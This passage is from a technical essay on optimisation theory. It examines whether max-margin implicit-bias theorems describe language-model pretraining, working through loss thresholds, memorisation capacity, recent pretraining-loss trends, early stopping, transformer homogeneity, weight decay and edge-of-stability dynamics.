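| 10⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2° |
| 10¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1° |

The loss falls by a factor of a million between the last two rows, while the angle halves. Since the loss falls like 1/t, the error in the direction is roughly proportional to 1/ln(1/loss). Soudry and colleagues conclude that the loss may have to be exponentially small before the weights are close to the max-margin solution. They give this as one reason it can help to keep training a classifier that already makes no mistakes on its training data. At a loss of 1 or more, ln(1/loss) is zero or negative, so the estimate doesn't apply.

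### The entry condition for deep networks

The theorems for deep networks apply only after the loss has fallen below a threshold. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states that earlier work on homogeneous networks required the mean exponential loss over n examples to be below 1/n at some point in training.

An example with score u (multiplied by its label, as before) contributes e⁻ᵘ to the sum of the losses. A misclassified example has a score of zero or less, so even one contributes at least 1 and keeps the mean at 1/n or above. A mean below this 1/n threshold therefore guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly. For cross-entropy, similar reasoning gives a threshold of (ln 2)/n, below which every correct token must have a probability above one half.

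For a corpus of n = 10¹³ predicted tokens, 1/n is 10⁻¹³. If every token had the same score, that score would have to be about 30, because e⁻³⁰ is about 10⁻¹³. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + 10⁻¹³ to 1, so standard training code would compute a loss of exactly zero for such a token.

Actual losses are about thirteen orders of magnitude higher. The small models mentioned earlier end pretraining at about 3 nats per token. Kimi-K2-Base reaches about 1.8, assuming a token averages four bytes. On code, which is easier to predict, OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8.

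Cai and colleagues extend the theorems to approximately homogeneous networks, but under a stricter condition. The loss must be below 1/n times a factor that shrinks as the weights grow, and how fast the factor shrinks depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity.

Pretraining runs therefore don't reach the state described in these theorems' conclusion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that the weights are heading somewhere else. But the result depends on the guarantee of perfect classification, and a language model with a loss of 1 nat is far from classifying its training text perfectly.

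### Whether a model could memorise its corpus

More training would not close this gap unless the network had enough capacity to store the corpus. When contexts are unique, the network has to memorise an amount equal to the language floor, about 2.4 bits per token on the earlier estimate.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store by training it on random text, which no general rule can predict. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. After training, they computed how many bits the model's predictions would save in encoding the dataset, and counted those bits as memorised. They repeated this with increasingly large datasets until the saving stopped growing.

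The plateau was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. The networks in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to large language models is an extrapolation.

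Other measurements differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to its own small transformers and finds only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity evidently depends on the architecture and training setup.

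Even the highest of these figures is far too low for a model to memorise its pretraining corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits, but memorising the corpus would take about 36 trillion. The table gives the same comparison for three of the runs described earlier.

| Run | Training tokens per parameter | Storage per token, in bits | Storage needed ÷ storage available |
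|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 0.0019 | about 1,200 |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B | 850 | 0.0042 | about 560 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B | 170 | 0.021 | about 110 |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 82 | 0.044 | about 54 |

The ratios for *Olmo 3* are somewhat too high because its corpus includes copies of some documents, which a model needs to store only once. The estimate of 2.4 bits could also be too high, particularly for code. But neither correction is nearly large enough to close the gap. The exact capacity figure also matters little, because a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits. Even if every bit of every weight in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stored training text, the model would have about a twelfth of the space it needs.

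The same arithmetic gives a limit on how far memorisation can lower the average loss. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used its whole capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter for memorising, its loss would fall by about 0.03 nats per token, and it would have no capacity left for anything general about language. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reduction would be about 0.001 nats per token.

The ratio of tokens to parameters gives a quick check for any run. A model can memorise its whole dataset at up to about 3.6/2.4 = 1.5 tokens per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Long contexts make a corpus nearly separable for a sufficiently large network, as the previous section showed, but current pretraining networks are much too small.

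Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real web text after removing duplicates. As the dataset grew, the networks memorised more until they reached capacity. Beyond that point they memorised less of each sequence, and their predictions on new text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages. They also tried to use loss to tell training sequences from unseen ones, and fitted a formula to the success rate. The formula predicts that, at 100 or more tokens per parameter, this method does no better than chance on an average sequence. A model may still memorise particular passages, especially ones that occur many times.

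### Whether losses are now heading to zero

Losses have recently begun to fall much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards. The record gives each model's log-perplexity before post-training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average cross-entropy per token in natural-log units, so it is the same kind of quantity as the other losses here. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99, GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and a later model that produced major results in mathematics was at about 0.76, which corresponds to an average probability of about 47 per cent for the actual next token.

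Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

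Some of the acceleration may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out dataset is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Loss is almost certainly falling, though. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls.

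The loss on held-out text can't reach zero, because the lowest loss any model can achieve on this kind of code is above zero. A loss of 0.76 falling by a steady 0.156 a year would reach zero in about five years, so the decline must slow before then. A steeper curve means that models are approaching the minimum sooner.

The theorems concern training loss. In a single pass over fresh text, the training code computes the loss on each batch before the model has trained on it, so training loss behaves much like held-out loss and approaches the same floor. Even if there were no floor and the loss fell by a fifth every year, about the current pace, getting from 0.76 to 10⁻¹³ would take about 130 years. The 2026 acceleration has made models much better at predicting code, but it has not brought pretraining noticeably closer to the regime of the max-margin theorems.

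### What training selects when it stops early

Stopping before the limit can produce a better model. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a linear classifier with more effective dimensions than training examples. The inputs are Gaussian, and each label is drawn at random from a logistic model with a true weight vector w*. The training set is separable because there are so many dimensions, but no classifier could predict every new label correctly. The same is true for text with unique contexts and a large enough network.

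If gradient descent stops at the right time, its loss on new data approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If it never stops, the weights keep growing and every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1. Since the labels are noisy, a fixed share of these confident predictions is wrong, so the loss on new data goes to infinity.

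The four-sentence example from the previous section behaves the same way. If A follows three times in four, the model's loss on new data is 0.562 on the plateau, which is the lowest possible value. When the weight on the shared feature reaches 20, the model is almost certain of A, and its average loss on new data is about 5.

The limit can also be worse at picking the more likely label. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues prove that every classifier that fits all n training labels has an error rate that exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Ignoring the constant, getting the excess down to 0.1 requires ln n = 100, or about 10⁴³ examples. With early-stopped gradient descent, the number of examples required grows only polynomially as the target excess shrinks.

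The reason early stopping works is an inequality that holds for smooth convex losses when the steps are small enough and training starts from zero. For every weight vector u,

$$L(w_t) + \frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} \;\le\; L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

where L is the training loss. The loss at step t is at most that of any other vector u plus a charge for u's length, and the charge falls as training continues. Early in training, gradient descent therefore does about as well as the best short weight vector. Reaching a very low loss takes long weights, which is where fitting the noise begins.

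Early stopping resembles training with an explicit penalty on the weights. Wu and colleagues compare the two by adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss and setting λ = 1/(ηt), so a longer run means a weaker penalty. The early-stopped weights and the minimiser of the penalised loss then differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415. In this setting, stopping early changes the selected solution. The penalised problem describes the new solution only roughly, because two vectors that are each within 45 degrees of the penalised minimiser can be at right angles to each other.

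The choice of stopping time is the most suggestive part for language models. In one of the two main bounds, training stops once the training loss is no higher than the loss of the true weights w* on the same data. For text, the equivalent would be stopping when the training loss reaches the language floor, which is well above zero. Pretraining runs stop above that floor, so in this respect they resemble the early-stopped classifier far more than the one trained indefinitely.

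Still, the theorem covers a linear model, and its stopping time depends on w*, which nobody knows in practice. Developers usually stop training when they have used up their planned tokens. The advantage of early stopping also depends on noisy labels. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier results imply no such advantage for noiseless data, and that the max-margin solution itself generalises well in some high-dimensional problems. Soudry and colleagues argue that longer training can improve a classifier even while its validation loss rises, because accuracy depends only on the direction of the weights. A language model's probabilities also depend on the length of the weights.

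### Whether a distant limit still gives the direction of drift

A defender of the limit theorems can reply that they are useful even if a run never gets close to the limit. If training always moves the weights towards the max-margin solution, we can still use the theorems to predict which way a model is drifting.

The four-sentence example partly supports this. In its max-margin solution, the weight on the shared feature is only 0.5, while the weights on the small separate features are 50 for each of the three A sentences and −150 for the B sentence. Under gradient flow from zero on the mean logistic loss, the weights at first move at 89 degrees to the direction of this solution. The angle falls to about 79 degrees by time 100 and about 27 degrees by time 1,000, so the weights drift towards the limit even on the plateau.

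However, the predictions hardly change. At time 1,000 the loss is only about 0.005 below its plateau, and the probability of A after an unseen sentence is still 0.75. The weights that have moved belong to tiny features, which contribute almost nothing to the scores. Throughout this stretch of training, the falling angle is therefore not a sign that the model is becoming overconfident on new sentences.

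The support is weaker for deep networks. Cai and colleagues prove that the normalised margin, which is the smallest score divided by a power of the length of the weights, rises almost steadily, but only after the entry condition holds. Before that, some example may have a negative score, and lengthening the weights then moves the normalised margin up towards zero even if that score doesn't improve. The margin can therefore rise without the network separating its data any better. In pretraining, it would also depend on the single worst-predicted token among trillions.

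Applying the drift argument to a language model would require a quantity that is meaningful while the model still gets many tokens wrong, and a proof or an experiment showing that training pushes it towards its value at the limit. The quantity should be measurable at successive checkpoints of a real run, and its movement would have to affect predictions during that run. It would also have to distinguish the proposed limit from its rivals. The scores of correct tokens would not do this, because almost any account of learning predicts that they rise as the loss falls.

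## Check whether the network scales as the theorem requires

The normalised margin is meaningful only if scores grow as a fixed power of the norm of the weights, as they do in a homogeneous network. Transformers are not homogeneous, and weight decay causes many of their weights to stop growing partway through a run.

### Size and direction

A two-layer ReLU network has the property in a simple form. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The network computes

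$$f(\theta; x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x)$$

where neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ and an output weight vⱼ, and θ stands for all the weights together. Multiplying θ by a positive number a multiplies every wⱼ·x by a. ReLU passes this factor on, and vⱼ contributes another, so the output grows by a². The network is homogeneous of order 2. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases (constants that a layer adds to its result) has order L.

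An output bias breaks the scaling rule. One neuron with w = 2 and v = 1 maps the input 3 to 6, and doubling both weights raises the output to 24. With an output bias of −8, the output is 6 − 8 = −2. Doubling all three parameters changes it to 24 − 16 = 8, so the predicted label flips even though the direction of the parameter vector is the same.

In a homogeneous network of degree L, the direction of the parameter vector θ alone determines the predicted label. If we write θ as a length ρ times a direction θ̂ of length 1, then f(θ; x) = ρᴸ f(θ̂; x), so the length only scales the score.

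The proofs also use a consequence known as Euler's theorem: the dot product of θ with the gradient of f equals L times f. With it, Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out how the length changes under gradient flow on the exponential loss:

$$\frac12 \frac{d\rho^2}{dt} = L \sum_n q_n e^{-q_n}$$

Here qₙ is the score of example n multiplied by its label. Once every example is classified correctly, every term is positive and the norm of the weights grows. Lyu and Li track a smoothed margin, log(1/ℒ)/ρᴸ, where ℒ is the total loss. The example with the smallest qₙ dominates the loss, so log(1/ℒ) is close to that qₙ. Gradient flow moves θ partly along its own direction and partly perpendicular to it. The movement along θ raises log(1/ℒ) at least in proportion to ρᴸ, so it cannot lower the smoothed margin. The perpendicular movement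 lowers the loss without increasing the norm, so it raises the smoothed margin.

Once the loss has passed the entry threshold described in the previous section, the smoothed margin therefore never falls. Lyu and Li prove that the loss then goes to zero and that the length grows without limit, like (log t)^(1/L). Every limit point of the direction is a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_n(\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for every } n$$

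A path can have many limit points. For example, Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for homogeneous networks made of standard layers by proving that the path of θ̂ has finite length. The direction therefore converges, and so does the normalised score of every training example.

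### A KKT point can miss the largest margin

The KKT conditions guarantee the largest margin in logistic regression, but not in networks. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows this with two neurons and two examples. The inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) both have the label +1. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second starts active on neither. The second neuron then gets no gradient and never changes. The first has to fit both inputs, which point in nearly opposite directions, so it turns towards (0, 1), a direction in which both inputs have a small component.

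The limiting direction corresponds to w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, with all the second neuron's weights at zero. Both scores are 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1, and the squared length of the weights is 8. Giving each input its own neuron produces the same scores with a squared length of about 3.9. Since the order is 2, the normalised margin is the score divided by the squared length, so gradient flow ends with a margin of 0.125, although about 0.26 is possible.

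The limit is not even a local optimum, because switching on the second neuron slightly would increase the margin. Vardi and colleagues show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large if the two inputs are close enough to opposite, and that standard random initialisation produces such a starting point with a fixed positive probability. Fully connected linear networks do reach the global optimum at any depth. For non-linear networks, the general theorem does not prove that gradient descent maximises the margin, even when every assumption holds.

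### A transformer, part by part

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a 24-layer language model in enough detail to check each part. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and no biases. Each layer updates a vector x in two steps:

$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{MLP}(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

Attention combines information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small feed-forward network. The "x +" and "h +" are residual connections, which add each step's input to its output. The table follows from these formulas if we ignore the tiny constant inside RMSNorm.

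| Weights to double | Effect |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | None, because RMSNorm follows them directly |
| Query or key matrix | None, because RMSNorm follows here too |
| Value matrix or attention output matrix | Doubles what attention adds, but not x |
| MLP gate matrix | Changes what the MLP adds by no fixed factor |
| The other two MLP matrices (either one) | Doubles what the MLP adds, but not h |
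| Gain of a normalisation layer inside the network | Doubles the input to the matrices that read from it |
| Final gain or unembedding | Doubles every logit |

Residual connections mix different powers. In a network with two one-number layers, each adding w times its input to that input, the output is

$$(1+w_1)(1+w_2)\,x = x + (w_1+w_2)\,x + w_1w_2\,x$$

Its terms have orders 0, 1 and 2, so no single power describes the whole.

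Softmax attention weights do not scale as a power of the parameters either. In a model without query and key normalisation, doubling the query and key matrices multiplies the attention scores by four. Scores of 1 and 0 give two tokens attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 4 and 0 give 0.98 and 0.02. The weights always add up to 1, so further scaling only brings them closer to 1 and 0.

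The gains of a normalisation layer are learned multipliers, one for each coordinate. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, point out that if a matrix takes its input from a normalisation layer, multiplying the matrix by c and dividing the gain by c leaves the function unchanged. The length of such a matrix is therefore meaningful only in combination with the gain. Some models also put gains on the normalised queries and keys, which makes the sharpness of attention adjustable again. Donaghy and colleagues removed these gains after a fault in their attention code made one of them grow steadily.

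Doubling the unembedding (the prediction head) doubles the logits, which preserves the ranking of the tokens but changes their probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while logits of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

If we multiply all the weights of this model by a, the final gain and the unembedding contribute a factor of a² to the logits. The last RMSNorm removes any scale the layers add, but the direction of its input still changes because the layers' outputs grow relative to what the residual connections carry. The logits therefore don't scale by a fixed factor, and they can't grow faster than a². In a 24-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation, they would grow like a²⁴.

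Anyone with a checkpoint can run the same test numerically: multiply one weight matrix by 2 and compare the logits before and after.

### Networks that are nearly homogeneous

Early experiments suggested that small departures from homogeneity do little harm. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks with and without biases on handwritten digits, and the normalised margin kept rising in both. Ji and Telgarsky saw the normalised scores settle in a DenseNet, an image classifier with biases and skip connections, and posed explaining this as an open problem.

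Cai and colleagues solved much of it. They call a network near-M-homogeneous if there are polynomials p and q, of degree at most M and with non-negative coefficients, such that

$$|\nabla f\cdot\theta - M f| \le p'(\|\theta\|), \qquad \|\nabla f\| \le q'(\|\theta\|), \qquad |f| \le q(\|\theta\|)$$

The first expression is zero in a homogeneous network, by Euler's theorem. Here it may grow with the weights, but no faster than the derivative p′, which is one power slower than the output can grow. In the residual example, M is 2 and the expression is |2 + w₁ + w₂| times |x|, which grows linearly in the weights while the output grows quadratically.

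The stricter entry condition from the previous section requires a loss below exp(−pₐ(‖θ‖))/n, where n is the number of examples and pₐ is a polynomial built from p. For the residual example with inputs of size 1 and ‖θ‖ = 10, this threshold is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷/n. The loss on a single example is easily low enough, because two weights of 7.07 give a score of 65 and a loss of e⁻⁶⁵. The loss on a pretraining corpus does not fall below even the weaker threshold of 1/n.

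If the loss gets that low, a slightly modified margin rises from then on, the weights grow without limit and their direction converges. With an additional smoothness condition, which plain ReLU does not meet, the limit is a KKT point of a max-margin problem. But that problem is about a different network, the leading part of f, which dominates when the weights are very large. In the residual example, the leading part is w₁w₂x, which omits the residual paths. This changes the selected solution, and the new one can describe the original network poorly when the weights are of realistic size. The leading part makes up 98 per cent of the output when both weights are 100, but less than 1 per cent when both are 0.1.

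The theory covers biases, residual connections, smooth activation functions, the gated MLP of current language models and two simplified kinds of attention. It also covers standard residual image networks (ResNets) without batch normalisation. Cai and colleagues say that normalisation layers and softmax, and therefore softmax attention, violate their definitions. The outputs of normalisation layers and softmax stay bounded however large the inputs become, which would correspond to order zero, but the definitions require an order M of at least 1. Cai and colleagues expect that the definitions can be extended.

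Normalisation creates a further obstacle. Suppose a network applies a matrix W, then RMSNorm with a gain g, then an output vector u. Multiplying all three by a multiplies the output by exactly a², so this network is homogeneous except at W = 0. But W is scale-invariant, and halving a scale-invariant matrix doubles its gradient, because the same small change in W now turns it twice as far. The gradient therefore grows without bound as W shrinks, but the definition requires a bounded gradient for a bounded θ. Gradient flow keeps the length of W constant while u and g grow, so W's share of θ̂ goes to zero and θ̂ approaches the region where the gradient is unbounded. At W = 0 itself, the input to RMSNorm is zero and can't be normalised. The constant inside a real RMSNorm caps the gradient, but it also means that W is no longer exactly scale-invariant.

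### Different rates for different weights

Giving each weight its own growth rate avoids this problem. In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) call a network quasi-homogeneous if there are rates λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, such that for every α, multiplying each weight θᵢ by exp(αλᵢ) multiplies the output by exp(α). In the two-layer ReLU network with an output bias, the bias gets rate 1 and the other weights get ½. If normalisation comes just before the last layer, that layer gets rate 1 and all earlier weights get 0.

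Even a complete transformer satisfies this definition. If the final gain and the unembedding each have a rate of ½ and everything else has a rate of zero, the condition holds whatever the rest of the network computes, including softmax.

Kunin and colleagues prove that gradient flow again leads to a KKT point, but in this case the problem is to minimise the norm of only the highest-rate weights. They assume a mean loss below 1/n, convergence of the suitably rescaled weights, and data that the network cannot separate without its highest-rate weights. For a classifier with a normalised last hidden layer, the problem is to minimise the norm of the last layer's weights while every example keeps a lead of at least 1. The earlier weights affect this problem only through the representations they produce. If they are flexible enough to produce any representation, the best solution has the pattern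 of neural collapse described earlier.

Ignoring the size of some weights can leave a smaller gap between a classifier's boundary and the data. Kunin and colleagues compare two linear classifiers on two balls of data whose centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1 from it. One classifier has a single weight per coordinate. The other builds some of its coefficients as products of several weights, which gives those weights a lower rate. Both classifiers are max-margin solutions, but the second solves a problem that ignores the size of the lower-rate weights. If the centres have a component of 0.5 along the product coordinates and the balls have radius 0.51, the first classifier leaves a gap of 0.49 between its boundary and the balls, and the second leaves about 0.15.

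Gradient flow keeps the length of scale-invariant weights constant, while gradient descent with finite steps makes it grow. Kunin and colleagues note that this difference could change their theorem.

### Scale-invariant weights under weight decay

Lengthening a scale-invariant matrix does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along the matrix and is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, a step of plain gradient descent then gives

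$$\|W - \eta g\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2$$

and the matrix always gets longer. A step of length 1 takes a matrix of length 10 to about 10.05. The same step turns a longer matrix by a smaller angle, so without decay the matrix learns ever more slowly.

Weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay coefficient. This shrinks the matrix in proportion to its length, so at some length the shrinkage cancels the growth. For plain gradient descent, this happens when ‖g‖/‖W‖ = √(2λ/η), by an argument van Laarhoven published in 2017. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) reports measurements from an image classifier with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, for which the formula gives 0.045. The layers' ratios soon reached that value and stayed there.

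Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the balance for AdamW. They assume that noise from the random choice of batches dominates the gradients, so that the weights move in a kind of random walk. Momentum spreads each gradient's effect over many steps. Because AdamW rescales every coordinate, a gradient in total moves a vector of C weights by a squared distance of about η²C, on average at right angles to the weights. The expected squared length therefore follows

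$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2 C$$

and settles where ‖w‖ ≈ √(ηC/2λ). At that length the weights turn per step by an angle of about

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

in radians, where β₁ is the momentum coefficient. Neither result depends on the size of the gradients or on the initial length. The angle acts as an effective learning rate, and it depends on η and λ only through their product.

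For the Open-1B run, with a peak η of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, these formulas give a root-mean-square weight of about 0.047 and a rotation of about 0.125 degrees per step. If every update pointed the same way, the weights could reach about 1/λ = 10. The squared length approaches equilibrium over a period of about 1/(2ηλ), which is 11,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens at the batch size used for most of the run. Donaghy and colleagues saw the query and key matrices stop growing after 120 to 180 billion of the 400 billion training tokens, which is two to three and a half such periods.

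The value matrices kept growing to the end, though more and more slowly. This fits the table above, since no normalisation layer directly follows them. But matrices can stop growing without exact scale invariance. In a 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW run by Wen and colleagues, the query, key and value matrices all grew during warm-up and shrank as the learning rate fell. Their gradients grew late in the run as the matrices shrank.

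The same paper directly tests the effective learning rate. Wen and colleagues trained two models with the same product ηλ, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses were nearly the same, but the tracked query and key matrices had norms about twice as large in the second model. So the decay coefficient has little effect on the training loss as a penalty on size, and here it mainly affects how fast the matrices change direction.

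Stronger weight decay also risks more frequent loss spikes, which *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports in transformers with five different arrangements of normalisation. The proposed mechanism is that weights with a smaller norm have larger gradients and a more sharply curved loss.

### What a bounded norm does to the theorems

The max-margin theorems require the scores to grow without limit, so that the examples with the smallest scores eventually supply all of the gradient. If the weights that set the scale of the scores stop growing, every example continues to contribute to the gradient, and training reaches a different solution.

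For the previous section's toy dataset with three copies of (1, 0), the max-margin direction is (1, 1). With the total exponential loss and a weight decay of 0.1, gradient descent with small steps settles at about (2.49, 1.75), which is 10 degrees away from that direction. With a decay of 0.001, it settles at about (6.18, 5.25), still 4.7 degrees away. Longer training does not reduce either angle, whereas without decay the angle would keep shrinking, however slowly.

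In a transformer, the final gain and the unembedding set the scale of the logits. In the Open-1B run, the norm of the unembedding peaked at about 100 billion tokens and then shrank under weight decay. Donaghy and colleagues report that the auxiliary z-loss kept the logit scale flat for the rest of the run. The theorem for quasi-homogeneous networks requires this scale to diverge, so its conclusion does not describe any state the run reached.

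Other runs need their own check. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash applies no weight decay to its prediction head, and the Open-1B run applies none to its gains, so the norm of a single matrix can be misleading. A safer check is to plot the typical gap between the highest logit and the others on a fixed set of text.

For scale-invariant weights, a bounded length does not limit what the network can compute. Wen and colleagues held the length of each attention and MLP matrix constant by rescaling it after every step. With Muon as the optimiser, models of 1.2 billion parameters reached losses for which AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 per cent more tokens. Muon with ordinary weight decay had an advantage over AdamW of only about 10 per cent. These matrices evidently do not need to grow for the model to train well.

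Convergence in direction fails for these matrices. In Ji and Telgarsky's proof, the direction follows a path of finite length. At equilibrium with a constant learning rate, however, each step turns the matrix by about the same angle, so the path's length grows in proportion to the number of steps. At 0.125 degrees per step, 10,000 steps add up to 1,250 degrees of turning, much of it back and forth. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth, as the Open-1B schedule does, reduces the equilibrium rotation to about 0.04 degrees per step. If such a matrix seems to settle late in a run, the cause may therefore be the schedule rather than the theorem's mechanism.

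## Check whether the steps are small enough

Gradient flow follows a smooth path through the space of weights, while real training moves in discrete steps. The path approximates training well only if the steps are small enough for the curvature of the loss. In neural networks, the curvature tends to rise during training until the steps are no longer small enough.

### When a step overshoots

Consider the loss L(x) = ½Sx², a parabola with curvature S and its minimum at zero. Its gradient is Sx, so gradient descent with step size η gives

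$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

Suppose S is 20 and x starts at 1. With η = 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps across the minimum every time but lands closer to it, reaching 0.11 after ten steps. With η = 0.1, the factor is −1, so x alternates between 1 and −1 forever. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and x reaches 6.2 after ten steps. The swings grow whenever η exceeds 2/S or, equivalently, the curvature S exceeds 2/η.

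The curvature of a loss with many weights can differ by direction. The largest curvature is called the sharpness, and it is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges along the sharpest direction once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, however flat the other directions are.

Theorems about gradient flow need no limit on sharpness, because the limit, 2/η, becomes infinite as the step size η goes to zero. Theorems about gradient descent usually assume that the step size is small enough to satisfy the limit, as those of Soudry and colleagues and of Thrampoulidis do. The standard tool is the descent lemma. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) states it this way: if the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, a step lowers the loss by at least η(2 − ηℓ)/2 times the squared length of the gradient, so the guaranteed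 decrease falls to zero at η = 2/ℓ.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that full-batch training usually ends up at this limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, using a small image classifier and η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness climbed to 200 in about 2,900 steps (progressive sharpening) and then hovered there. The loss then often rose from one step to the next but fell over longer stretches. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

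### How the swings lower the curvature

A two-weight example shows why such a run does not diverge. Let the loss be ½cx², where x and c are both weights and c is positive. The loss forms a valley whose floor is the line x = 0, and c is the curvature across it. With η = 0.1, the limit on c is 20. Suppose training starts just off the floor, at x = 0.1, with c = 22.

| Step | Distance from the floor | Curvature c |
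|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 22.00 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 21.96 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 20.68 |
| 22 | 3.14 | 19.81 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 17.58 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 17.50 |

The swings grow at first, as they would on a parabola. But the gradient with respect to c is x²/2, which is positive on both sides of the valley, so every step lowers c. Once c drops below 20, the swings die out. Gradient flow from the same starting point goes straight to the valley floor and stops at c = 21.9999, where the valley is sharper than where gradient descent ends up.

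Damian and colleagues showed that this happens on general loss functions. At a distance x along the sharpest direction u, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S$$

with L and S evaluated at the centre of the swing. The middle term changes sign from one side to the other and drives the swings. The last term keeps its sign, so the steps also move the weights towards lower sharpness.

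In a neural network, following the loss gradient usually raises the sharpness at the same time, at some rate α. Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η, and β the squared length of ∇S. Then

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{\beta}{2}x_t^2\right)$$

and training goes through a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness climbs by about ηα per step.
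2. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and the swings grow exponentially.
3. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the swings lower the sharpness faster than the loss gradient raises it.
4. The sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings shrink and the climb resumes.

Damian and colleagues proved that self-stabilisation keeps gradient descent close to a path that lowers the loss while holding the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes, among other conditions, that only one direction is unstable. The constraint on sharpness is itself an implicit bias, which gradient flow does not have.

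### Averaging out the swings

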